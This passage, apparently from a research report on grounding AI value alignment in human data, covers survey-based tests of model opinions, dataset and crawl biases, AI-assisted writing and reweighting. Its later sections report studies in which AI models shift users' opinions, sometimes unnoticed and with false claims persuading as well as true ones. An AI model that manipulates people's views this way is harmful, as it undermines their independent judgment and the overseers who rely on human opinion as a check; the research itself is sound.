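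The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of this map. When the prompt named the country but no year, the models placed it 0.15 to 0.24 units from its most recent surveyed position, with Gemini the closest and Qwen the furthest. When the prompt named no country, they were 0.49 to 0.62 units off.

The models did much worse at reproducing change over time. Their picture of a country matched a survey wave that was on average 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the latest. Ten countries had moved steadily in one direction, and the models typically reproduced only 45 to 68 per cent of that movement. For the six countries that had reversed course, the four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases. Naming the year of the latest survey in the prompt made almost no difference. A model can therefore look accurate against one wave and still be several years behind for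 many countries.

These results concern how well models describe other people's opinions. An anchor also has to test the opinions a model itself expresses, because a model may describe a population's views correctly without expressing the same views. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a large gap between leading models' own values and the human average.

Durmus and colleagues found a similar gap with an early Anthropic model. The model gave a probability of 1.35 per cent to choosing a strong economy over a good democracy, whereas 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy. Asking the model to answer as a Russian could exaggerate Russian opinion. Its probability of calling sex between unmarried adults "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8 to 73.9 per cent, although only about 31 per cent of Russians had given that answer.

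### Wording and forced choices

Surveys work on people because most people give roughly the same answer however the interviewer phrases the question. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed that this didn't hold for ten models from 2023. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and no neutral answer.

When the prompt listed the four answers but didn't insist on a choice, one version of GPT-3.5 chose an answer for only one of 62 statements, and even the most compliant model avoided choosing about a quarter of the time. Earlier studies had mostly dealt with this by ordering the model to pick one, but forced answers changed with small changes in wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements,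 and a Mistral model did so on 14. For both models, changing the wording could shift the test result by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

Röttger and colleagues also asked both models to take a clear stance in a blog post or similar text. On about a third of the statements, the models switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to mostly disagreeing. They didn't switch the other way on any statement. A survey score may therefore poorly predict what a model writes for its users.

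The direction of a model's opinions may be more stable than their exact position. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed answer choices as the only practical way to compare millions of answers, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the test under every wording.

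Another reply is that methods have improved. Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages instead of a single choice and averaged ten attempts. They cite tests of this approach in which changing the prompt hardly affected the answers (correlations above 0.96). But those tests used questions about the populations of different countries, which a model can answer consistently without having a settled view of its own. Forced choice also remains a problem when models are asked for their own opinions, as Yakura and colleagues found with GPT-5.5.

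In practice, a developer who uses a survey as a yardstick should fix the prompts as well as the questions. The developer can write several dozen wordings once, run old and new models on all of them, and compare the averages. This keeps a change in the prompt from being mistaken for a change in the model's values. It doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use, so Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that resemble the intended application, such as having the model write about a political issue. The results are harder to compare with a survey, because people answered the original questions by choosing from a list.

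### Test answers in the training data

Anyone can download these datasets, so later models have probably read many of the questions and some of the human answers. This problem grows as a dataset ages. It is especially likely with ETHICS, because its longer stories come from Reddit, where other users' verdicts were already public.

Leaked answers do less harm to a survey than to a mathematics test, because a model that has learned the published percentages can still report what people said. But its score no longer shows how it would answer a question whose results were not in its training data, and it may repeat the right figures in a test while expressing other views in conversation. The lag that Daryani and colleagues found is some evidence against simple memorisation, since a model that had memorised the latest results should have matched them. It could still be repeating older results,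 which have been quoted online for longer.

Developers can reduce the problem by testing models on questions that nobody has turned into a benchmark. OpinionQA uses 15 of the first 92 surveys from Pew's American Trends Panel. The others contain many more questions that people answered before ChatGPT. Pew has published results from these too, but models are less likely to have seen them in the format of a test.

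### Whose judgments the labels record

A national survey asks each question of a thousand people or more, while most items in the moral datasets are labelled by very few. Forbes and colleagues collected 365,000 sets of labels for 292,000 rules, so at least three quarters of the rules have no more than one set. If 70 per cent of people find an action acceptable, a single randomly chosen worker will record the minority view 30 per cent of the time. Workers also had to guess what share of people would agree with a rule, which isn't the same as asking those people.

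A subset of 400 rules, each labelled by fifty workers, is a better reference point. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses this subset, but the public files don't include the workers' gender, age or income, so the researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for this information.

ETHICS has several people check each example and keeps only those on which they largely agree. For the Reddit stories, Hendrycks and colleagues required at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. They also told writers to avoid divisive subjects such as capital punishment. This makes ETHICS a good test of whether a model knows that taking cash from a lost wallet is wrong, but much less useful for detecting AI influence, which is likely to matter most on questions where people disagree. A separate set of about 1,000 contested stories would suit that purpose better, because a developer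 could check whether successive models become more one-sided about them.

People within one group can agree with each other and still disagree with people in another group. The workers for the ETHICS dataset lived in the United States, Canada and Britain. When people in India judged its everyday moral stories, they matched the dataset's labels 93.9 per cent of the time. A model that scores 98 per cent therefore agrees with the original workers more often than the Indian participants did, but that doesn't mean its moral judgment is better than theirs.

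The Commonsense Norm Bank is larger but still has these problems, because it copies the labels of older datasets unchanged. Some of those labels come from ETHICS, so good results on both datasets are partly the same result counted twice. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) adds that nobody has shown the Norm Bank's situations to be a representative sample, and that many of its judgments aren't moral ones. Delphi, for instance, called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy. The Moral Machine has a very large number of answers, but they come from people who chose to visit the site and concern a kind of accident that hardly anyone will ever face.

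Defenders can reply that biased datasets still reveal change, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high will correctly show that someone has gained three. If a new model disagrees with thousands of labels that its predecessor matched, the developer has a reason to investigate, whoever the workers were. This reply justifies using the datasets to flag changes for investigation, but not training a model towards the labels, because the biases would then become part of the alignment target.

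### Matching the average and being right

A model could match a survey perfectly and still be wrong. A model that matched American opinion in 1996 would have opposed same-sex marriage about 70 per cent of the time. Santurkar and colleagues point out that closer agreement with some groups could mean agreeing with racist views, and that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They describe OpinionQA as a probe that helps developers understand a model, and warn against treating it as a benchmark to maximise.

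A model that matches the public on each question separately may also not combine opinions as people do. Suppose half the public supports both higher taxes and stricter gun laws, and the other half opposes both. A model that answers each question by an independent coin toss would match the public's split on both questions, but half of its pairs of answers would support one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in this population does.

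These tests are most defensible when survey data is used only to establish what people thought, and the developer's written specification sets out where the model should depart from it. A developer might decide, for example, that the model should defend equal treatment even in countries where most respondents reject it. With a fixed survey, outsiders can see how large that departure is and ask for the reason. Unplanned departures are the most likely to indicate AI influence or a fault in training.

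### A fixed wave and a repeated survey

A fixed wave shows how far a model has moved from an old record, but not whether people have moved too. Suppose 50 per cent of respondents supported a policy in 2021, 58 per cent support it in a new survey, and the model expresses 60 per cent support:

60 − 50 = (60 − 58) + (58 − 50)

The model's 10-point gap from the fixed wave looks alarming alone, while its 2-point gap from the new survey looks harmless. A developer who has both surveys knows that the model is close to current opinion and that opinion has moved by 8 points. The surveys don't show how much of that change AI caused.

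However, new models come out more often than new waves of repeated surveys. The World Values Survey releases a wave only every five to ten years, according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026). In July 2026, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) still used the 2017–2022 wave, the latest available, to test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The General Social Survey is more frequent but covers only one country.

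Sampling error also hides small changes. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, a result near 50 per cent is accurate to within about 3 points, and the difference between two such surveys to within about 4.4, so they could detect the 8-point change in the example but not a 2-point change. Daryani and colleagues had three or four waves per country, and for 20 of the 40 countries they couldn't say with confidence whether values had moved steadily, reversed or done neither.

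Comparisons over time also depend on asking the same questions in the same way. The World Values Survey mostly does this, but its list of qualities that children might learn grew from ten to eleven in the latest wave, which slightly changes the choice. Some countries omit questions in some years, and Daryani and colleagues found these gaps mainly in politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. The General Social Survey moved largely from face-to-face interviews to web questionnaires in 2021 because of the pandemic, so some apparent changes of opinion around then may come from the new method.

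### In-person samples and online panels

A survey conducted after 2022 needs safeguards against AI-written answers, which weren't necessary in 2019. The safest design is to interview a *probability sample* in person. Researchers choose such a sample at random, and everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. An *opt-in panel* is riskier because anyone can sign up and members answer surveys online, usually for money.

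Random selection makes it very hard to get into the sample on purpose. Someone who runs a hundred AI agents can register them with an opt-in panel, but can't sign them up for a random sample. Random selection also limits the effect of the few heavy users who, as Sehgal and colleagues found, account for most AI-assisted submissions. Such a person might answer hundreds of online surveys a year, but has no better chance than anyone else of being selected, and counts only once if selected. Random selection can also reach people who never go online, whom online panels miss.

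Interviews also make it hard for respondents to consult a chatbot without the interviewer noticing, because they have to answer aloud within a few seconds. Pew's American Trends Panel lacks this protection because its members answer online. Pew recruits them at random, so outsiders can't join with invented identities, but a real member could still paste a question into a chatbot.

In-person surveys cost much more than online ones, many people refuse to take part, and some give a more respectable answer to an interviewer than they would on a screen. If a new in-person survey differs from an old online one, a developer can't tell how much of the difference comes from the interviewer's presence. The cleanest comparison comes from repeating the old questions with the same sampling and interviewing methods, even where a newer method would be cheaper.

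## People and languages missing from human-only data

In-person surveys can reach people who never go online, but most other anchors can't. A frozen corpus contains only what people had put on the web by the cutoff. Verified authorship requires a device and often an identity document, and most rater pools recruit online. A rule that accepts only unaided writing excludes people who rely on AI to express themselves. If the missing people hold different values from the rest, an anchor can be free of AI influence and still misrepresent what people think.

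### Languages on the old web

*MAIN PROJECT* (2022), by OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimated each language's share of speakers and of web content in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The table compares these estimates with 2021 language shares for Common Crawl from *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025).

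| Language | Share of speakers | Estimated share of web content | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.0% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Chinese | 14.7% | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| Spanish | 5.2% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Hindi | 5.8% | 3.8% | Not listed separately |

English's share of Common Crawl is about three and a half times its share of speakers, while Chinese's is only about a third. Part of the imbalance reflects who was online, since only 41 per cent of Hindi speakers were, compared with 65 per cent of English speakers. But 71 per cent of Chinese speakers were online, so the shortage of Chinese must have another cause, probably Common Crawl's choice of pages to copy. The size of that effect is uncertain because OBDILCI estimates web content indirectly. W3Techs put Chinese at 1.3 per cent of web content in 2022 and English at 63.7 per cent. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data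 has always been biased towards English.

African languages had 9.2 per cent of the world's speakers but 2.9 per cent of web content, according to FUNREDES's *INDICATORS OF LANGUAGES IN THE INTERNET, V3, March 2022* (2022). About 30 per cent of their speakers were online.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the shares of 30 languages in a March 2026 crawl. Icelandic, with 370,000 speakers, has nearly four times as many pages as Tagalog, with 80 million speakers. Filipinos write much of their web content in English, so they are better represented than the Tagalog figure suggests. The imbalance isn't new. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that Hindi was outside the top 20 languages other than English in an earlier sample of Common Crawl.

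Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are missing. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) counted 160 in Common Crawl, 100 of them large languages with institutional support. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), the clean text available in smaller languages often comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings. A model trained on such text would learn more about scripture and politicians' speeches than about what most speakers think.

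### What a word filter removed from C4

Cleaning a corpus can remove more people's writing. Google built C4, a widely used English dataset, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the pages before and after this step. They used a model trained on 60 million tweets to assign each page to the variety of English it most resembled.

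| Variety of English | Pages removed by the word list | Share of the pages left |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The list was meant to remove offensive pages, but only 31 per cent of a sample of removed pages fell into groups of mostly sexual documents. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of these and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22 per cent of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay". Several of these inoffensive pages discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage, so the filter removed part of a moral debate that an anchor ought to record.

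A developer can undo this loss, because the old snapshot still exists and Dodge and colleagues published a version of C4 without the word-list filter. But the figures above imply that this would raise the share of African American English only from 0.07 to about 0.11 per cent. Most of the shortage therefore comes from the crawl or from other filters, such as C4's strict test for whether a page is in English. These percentages measure dialect rather than authorship, and many Black Americans write standard English on the web. The model used to identify the dialect was also trained on tweets and may misjudge longer pages.

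### Young people and publishers who withdraw

Hardly anyone now under 22 was an adult when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In ten years, the same will be true of people up to about 32. Most text in a frozen corpus is also several years older than the corpus's cutoff. Dodge and colleagues estimate that 92 per cent of a sample of C4's pages dated from 2011 to 2019, when someone who is 20 in 2026 was between five and 13. Some of these people posted online as teenagers before 2022, but what a person wrote at 14 is weak evidence of what she values at 30. They will also have the longest experience of AI, which old text covers poorly for everyone.

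Publishers can withdraw their work from a corpus even after its cutoff date. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that websites' terms of service restricted the use of about 45 per cent of C4. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's archives still held articles that publishers had asked it to remove, and Common Crawl published a reply. A developer who keeps such articles overrides the publishers' wishes, but deleting them may change the balance of opinion in the corpus.

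Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper that found models lose almost no general knowledge when developers respect websites' requests not to be crawled. This finding is less reassuring about values, because other sites usually repeat a newspaper's facts but may not repeat the arguments in its editorials. Before deleting pages from sites that opt out, a developer could classify the positions those pages take and check whether the remaining pages take different ones.

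### Who joins verified schemes and rater pools

The World Bank has estimated that roughly 850 million people have no official proof of identity, so they couldn't pass an ordinary identity check. Others have documents but good reasons not to use them. For example, a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality might have posted anonymously in 2015, and an old crawl may contain what he wrote. Even a personhood credential might not reassure him, because he would have to trust its issuer. Nobody seems to have measured how many people refuse identity checks for such reasons.

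Rater pools are small enough for researchers to describe in detail. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) contains the judgments of 1,500 people from 75 countries, recruited through Prolific. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that 300 participants in the United States and 300 in Britain matched their country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. The matching made those two samples more representative of their countries, but it also meant that two countries with about 5 per cent of the world's population supplied over 40 per cent of the participants. More than 65 per cent of all participants were white, half were under 35, and at most 7 per cent were 65 or older.

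Earlier pools of raters were much narrower. The demographic figures for one early Anthropic study cover 28 raters, none of them over 54. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, and 28 people would be a very poor sample for a survey.

Newer datasets have more raters but not always wider coverage. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 paid people in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India. It includes a subset for each country balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Community Alignment gives a better picture of those five countries than PRISM could, but it doesn't cover any others.

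Ordinary users are a less balanced group than paid raters. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of these, 76.3 per cent were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9 per cent of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. A sample that matched internet users would have included about 86 conversations in those three languages.

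Money alone may not be enough to recruit the people missing from human-only data. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) wanted people in five countries to judge which of two model answers better fitted their country's values. The recruitment platform Prolific didn't have enough participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so the researchers ran the test only in India, Brazil and Japan.

For training data, they recruited no one. Instead, they had language models turn a sample of answers from an international survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries into invented conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. This covers countries that rater pools miss, but it brings AI-written text back into the preference data. The rewriting may also have removed some of the differences between countries. A classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4 per cent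 of the time using the survey answers, and 78.0 per cent using the AI-written replies. The two tests used different representations of the data, so the rewriting may not explain the whole drop.

### People who write with AI

A human-only rule affects some writers more than others. In 2025, the detector that Isley and colleagues used flagged essays from 69 per cent of international applicants and 39 per cent of domestic ones. If a curator started with equal numbers of each and rejected everyone with a flagged essay, international applicants would fall from 50 to 34 per cent of the pool, even if every flag were correct.

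Some disabled people can hardly write unaided. In 2024, Shanqing Cai and colleagues at Google described SpeakFaster, a system for people with motor neurone disease who type with their eyes. The user enters little more than the first letters of the words, and a language model suggests full sentences. Two users wrote 29 to 60 per cent faster than with their usual method. In a writing log, whole sentences would appear at once, much as they do when someone pastes a chatbot's answer, so this writing could fail a check based on such logs, as ordinary dictation already has.

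The case for accepting these texts is that an anchor should record people's values, and who chose the words matters only if it changes the values expressed. We attribute a speech to the minister who approved it, even if an aide wrote it, and testimony to the witness, even if an interpreter translated it. SpeakFaster's users decide what to say before the model suggests anything, and they reject sentences that don't fit. Excluding their texts would treat their disability as a reason not to count their opinions.

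The counterargument is that writers often approve changes they wouldn't have made themselves. Tsirtsis and colleagues found consistent shifts in opinion even when they instructed models to preserve the author's meaning. In an experiment published in 2025, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues had 118 people in India and the United States write about their own culture, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Second-language writers may also be less able to notice when a word is too strong.

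Machine translation is riskiest for speakers of languages with little text online, who most need it. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Translation quality correlated strongly with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl (r = 0.86). A Tagalog speaker who relies on a model to contribute to an English-language dataset is therefore likely to get a less faithful translation than a German speaker.

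Neither argument is decisive, because both exclusion and assistance can distort the result. Suppose that 40 per cent of people write with AI and 70 per cent of them support a policy, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. True support is 58 per cent. If AI edits make the assisted writers appear 75 per cent in favour, a developer who keeps their texts will record 60 per cent, and one who drops them will record 50 per cent. The errors are

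error from keeping = share assisted × shift caused by AI = 0.4 × 5 = 2 points

error from dropping = share assisted × difference between the groups = 0.4 × 20 = 8 points

For an average like this one, keeping the AI-assisted texts is better whenever AI shifts the assisted writers' apparent opinion by less than their real opinion differs from everyone else's. Dropping the texts is better if the two groups think alike, since the developer then loses little. The numbers here are invented, and a developer who has only the edited texts can't measure either the shift or the difference between the groups.

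A curator can ask writers who use AI assistance for more than the finished text. A second-language writer could also submit a draft in her own language for a human translator, and a disabled writer could mark a position on a simple scale before starting. The curator can then compare these with the finished text to estimate how far the AI shifted it. This seems fairer than banning AI-assisted text and more informative than accepting every text as it stands, although it makes more work for people who already find writing hard.

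### What reweighting can repair

If a group is present but too small, a developer can give its members more weight:

weight = share of population / share of data

A group with 10 per cent of the population and 2 per cent of the data gets a weight of 10/2, or 5, and everyone else gets 90/98, or about 0.92. If 80 per cent of the group and 50 per cent of everyone else support a policy, the unweighted result is 50.6 per cent support, and the weighted result is the correct 53 per cent.

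The correction costs precision because the result now depends heavily on 20 people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 1,327 ≈ 754

The 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 754 from a balanced sample, so the margin of error grows from 3.1 to about 3.6 points. Weighting doesn't improve estimates for the group itself. With 20 people, a result near 50 per cent still has a margin of about 22 points. If one of them copied a chatbot's answer, that answer would count five times.

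Real gaps can require much larger weights. Tagalog speakers are about 1 per cent of the world's population, so by Burkert and colleagues' figures their pages would need a weight of roughly 100. In pretraining, this would mean showing the model the same few pages a hundred times, which makes it more likely to memorise them. If most of a small language's text is the Bible, the weight also increases the Bible's influence on the model.

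Weighting also assumes that the people in the data resemble the missing members of their group. In 2022, the 30 per cent of African-language speakers who were online were probably younger, richer and more urban than the rest, so giving them more weight would have amplified their views without adding anyone else's. Weighting can't represent a group with no data at all, so it can't recover the adult opinions of people who were 15 in 2021, or the written views of a community whose language isn't on the web.

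### Commissioned writing, speech and community-held data

The direct remedy for too small a group is to recruit more of its members. Crossley and colleagues paid 12 dollars an essay. At that rate, expanding the group in the example from 20 people to 100 would cost 960 dollars and reduce its margin of error from 22 points to about 10. Recruitment would cost extra, particularly where online platforms have few members, but the total would still be modest for a set of evaluation questions. The new essays would also come from people who may have formed their views with AI.

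Recorded speech can include people who can't write or don't write in their first language. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) gives figures for Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings. Kinyarwanda, with about 13 million speakers, has 2,384 hours from 1,131 people. Hausa, with over 90 million speakers, has 12 hours from 40 people, and Pashto has two hours from nine. Organised recruitment evidently affects the amount of recorded speech more than the number of speakers does. But most Common Voice contributors read prepared sentences aloud, so the recordings show that people will take part but contain no information about their values. Anchoring alignment targets in speech would require interviews, which take more time and skill.

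Collecting speech also excludes some people. *CANDOR* (2026) combines recordings of people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to control. English speakers make up 1,325 of its 2,057 dysarthric speakers, and 1,236 of those come from a single project. Four African languages account for 79 speakers in total. Software trained on so few voices may transcribe dysarthric speech badly, so a curator would need human transcribers and should offer writing as an alternative.

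Communities can also collect and control their own data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people in ten days in 2018. It licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori. Such organisations can often recruit people who wouldn't trust an AI company. Some also hold dated radio programmes and interviews from before 2022 in languages with almost no web text, which no new project can supply.

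Common Crawl asks speakers for web addresses to add to its public crawl. By September 2025, 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). Pages captured from now on would come too late for a frozen corpus, but a developer could check whether the Internet Archive had copied the same sites before the cutoff.

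Community control can conflict with the purpose of an anchor, because a community may change or withdraw its data and outsiders can't freely inspect the data. A community could reduce the conflict by keeping a set of questions and answers private and publishing only its hash. Developers would submit a model for testing and receive a score, and the questions would stay out of training data. It would still be unclear whose answers the set should contain, since the people who run a broadcaster or a language council may not share the values of the community's younger or poorer members.

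## Updating an anchor when people's own views are shaped by AI

No check on a writer or rater can rule out that her opinion came from a chatbot. A developer who wants to update an anchor with newer opinions therefore has to estimate how much of each change in opinion AI caused.

### Opinions after writing or talking with AI

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, and the others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either for or against social media. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. The two assistants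 shifted opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which are small effects. More than half of the participants whose assistant contradicted their views still found its suggestions balanced.

Asking people what they used to think doesn't fully solve the problem. At the end of the study, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had believed before the task, and these recollections had also shifted, by 0.14 standard deviations.

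This experiment covered a single topic and used a now very old model. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw.

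Conversation can have a much larger effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, AI models raised agreement by about 13 points and elite competitive debaters raised it by 8.3. The AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Persuasion depended closely on how many checkable claims the persuader made, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

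The researchers had instructed these models to persuade, which ordinary assistants usually aren't told to do, so the 13 points are a better measure of what a developer could achieve on purpose than of what chatbots do to public opinion now. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' usual political leanings also influence users' attitudes.

### How long the shifts last

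A shift in someone's opinion matters for an anchor mainly if it lasts until someone records that opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

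One study found no fading, but its evidence is weaker. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate immoral acts on a nine-point scale and discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Ratings of the acts it defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and stood at 6.8 two weeks later. But extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second attempt even without persuasion. The comparison scenarios would hardly show this, because their ratings averaged about 5.5 and shifts from the high and low ends would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further checks excluded this explanation.

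Even effects that fade can add up if people use AI every day. Suppose an assistant moves a user by 0.1 points a day, too little for any of these experiments to detect, and 40 per cent of each push remains after 30 days. If the effect fades at a constant rate, about 97 per cent survives each day, and

long-run shift = daily push / (1 − share kept per day) = 0.1 / 0.03 ≈ 3.3 points

The estimate could be too high, because an assistant probably becomes less persuasive as it repeats itself. It could also be too low, because an effect fading at this constant rate would almost disappear after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh of it remained. No experiment has yet followed people's political opinions through years of ordinary AI use.

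### Changes in vocabulary

The most direct evidence that AI affects unaided expression comes from speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 unscripted podcast episodes, in a dataset that now runs to April 2026. They compared the frequency of each word that ChatGPT favours with that of a blend of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above this baseline 13 to 18 months after the release, then fell to 15 per cent below it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common.

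Other studies support weaker conclusions. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found more AI-style words in talks at machine-learning conferences, but speakers often prepare such talks in writing. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in the use of such words in unscripted speech, but no significant increase for "delve", and it did not firmly attribute the rise to AI.

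Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 3 per cent of participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

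Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an independent anchor. This is strictly true, but the change they measured is concentrated in a small part of the vocabulary. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 13 clearly became more common. A speaker can also switch from "careful" to "meticulous" without changing her opinions. The study shows that people can pick up habits from AI without noticing, but it doesn't show how far their opinions have moved.

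The decline of "delve" also gives little reason to expect that AI's influence on opinions will fade. Speakers apparently began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's later models used it less. People who pick up an argument against inheritance tax from an AI don't have that reason to drop it, because the argument isn't known as a sign of AI.

### Whether a view shaped by AI is still one's own

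Some would object to correcting for AI influence at all. We don't discount a voter's views because she got them from a teacher or a novel. If she heard an argument from a chatbot, thought about it and agreed, the view is hers, and a developer who discounts that view is deciding which of her reasons count. AI may also leave people better informed. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people who discussed a factual misconception with an AI tutor believed it less ten days later than those who read a textbook passage, though the gap had narrowed somewhat by two months.

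An AI developer can influence people and then treat their answers as the target for its next model, whereas a textbook publisher doesn't usually use its readers' opinions to decide what the next edition should teach. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to them. Readers can also choose among thousands of authors, but a few companies supply most of the chatbots.

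State schools weaken this contrast, because a single government may control what millions of children learn. But outsiders can read and dispute a curriculum, which is harder to do with chatbot conversations because they are private and each one is different. We would also be wary of a government that cited its former pupils' approval as independent proof that its curriculum was right.

Both positions can be correct because they concern different questions. A view shaped by AI still belongs to the person who holds it, and it should count fully when she votes. But it is weak evidence that a developer's model has the right values, because the developer's earlier model may have supplied the view. This is a reason to keep such views in the survey but estimate separately how much AI contributed to any change in people's views.

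Telling people that AI is influencing their views may not be enough to remove the influence. According to Teng and colleagues, biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes even when researchers had warned them about the bias.

### Comparing heavy and light users

A simple comparison of people who use AI a lot with people who hardly use it can't reliably estimate AI's contribution to their views, because people choose whether to use it. Heavy users may be younger or more urban, for instance, and may have held different opinions before they started using AI.

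A *panel*, a group of people whom researchers question repeatedly, reduces this problem if it began before 2022. Researchers can then compare changes instead of levels:

AI effect = change among heavy users − change among light users

The panel's old answers are also more reliable than what people now remember having thought. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without AI, and that AI didn't affect the light users. The table uses invented figures on support for a policy to show how much the result depends on the second assumption.

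| | Heavy users (40%) | Light users (60%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in 2021 | 50% | 45% | 47% |
| Support in 2026 | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Change | +10 | +5 | +7 |
| AI's part, if light users are unaffected | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| AI's part, if light users pick up 3 points second-hand | 8 | 3 | 5 |

In the first case, people's views shifted by 5 points for their own reasons and by another 2 because of AI. In the second, 2 points came from their own reasons and 5 from AI, but the survey answers are identical. People who rarely use AI can still be influenced by it through friends, colleagues or newspapers that use it.

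Evidence on such second-hand influence is limited and mixed. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a well-connected source spread its preferred word to people who never had contact with that source. In a health-care experiment, *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found no spillover from patients who had a chatbot to those who didn't. But patients who share a doctor are probably less likely to pass opinions to one another than friends or colleagues are.

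The first assumption can also fail. If rents rose fastest in the cities where most heavy AI users live, those users' views on housing would have changed more than other people's even without AI. Panels also lose members over time, and for people who are now 20, they contain no answers they gave as adults before 2022.

Researchers sometimes use old posts in place of a panel. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares comments by the same authors before and after ChatGPT's release. Liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning authors moved in opposite directions. Comparing the same authors over time controls for fixed differences between them, but a chatbot may have written some of the later comments, so the authors' own views may not have changed.

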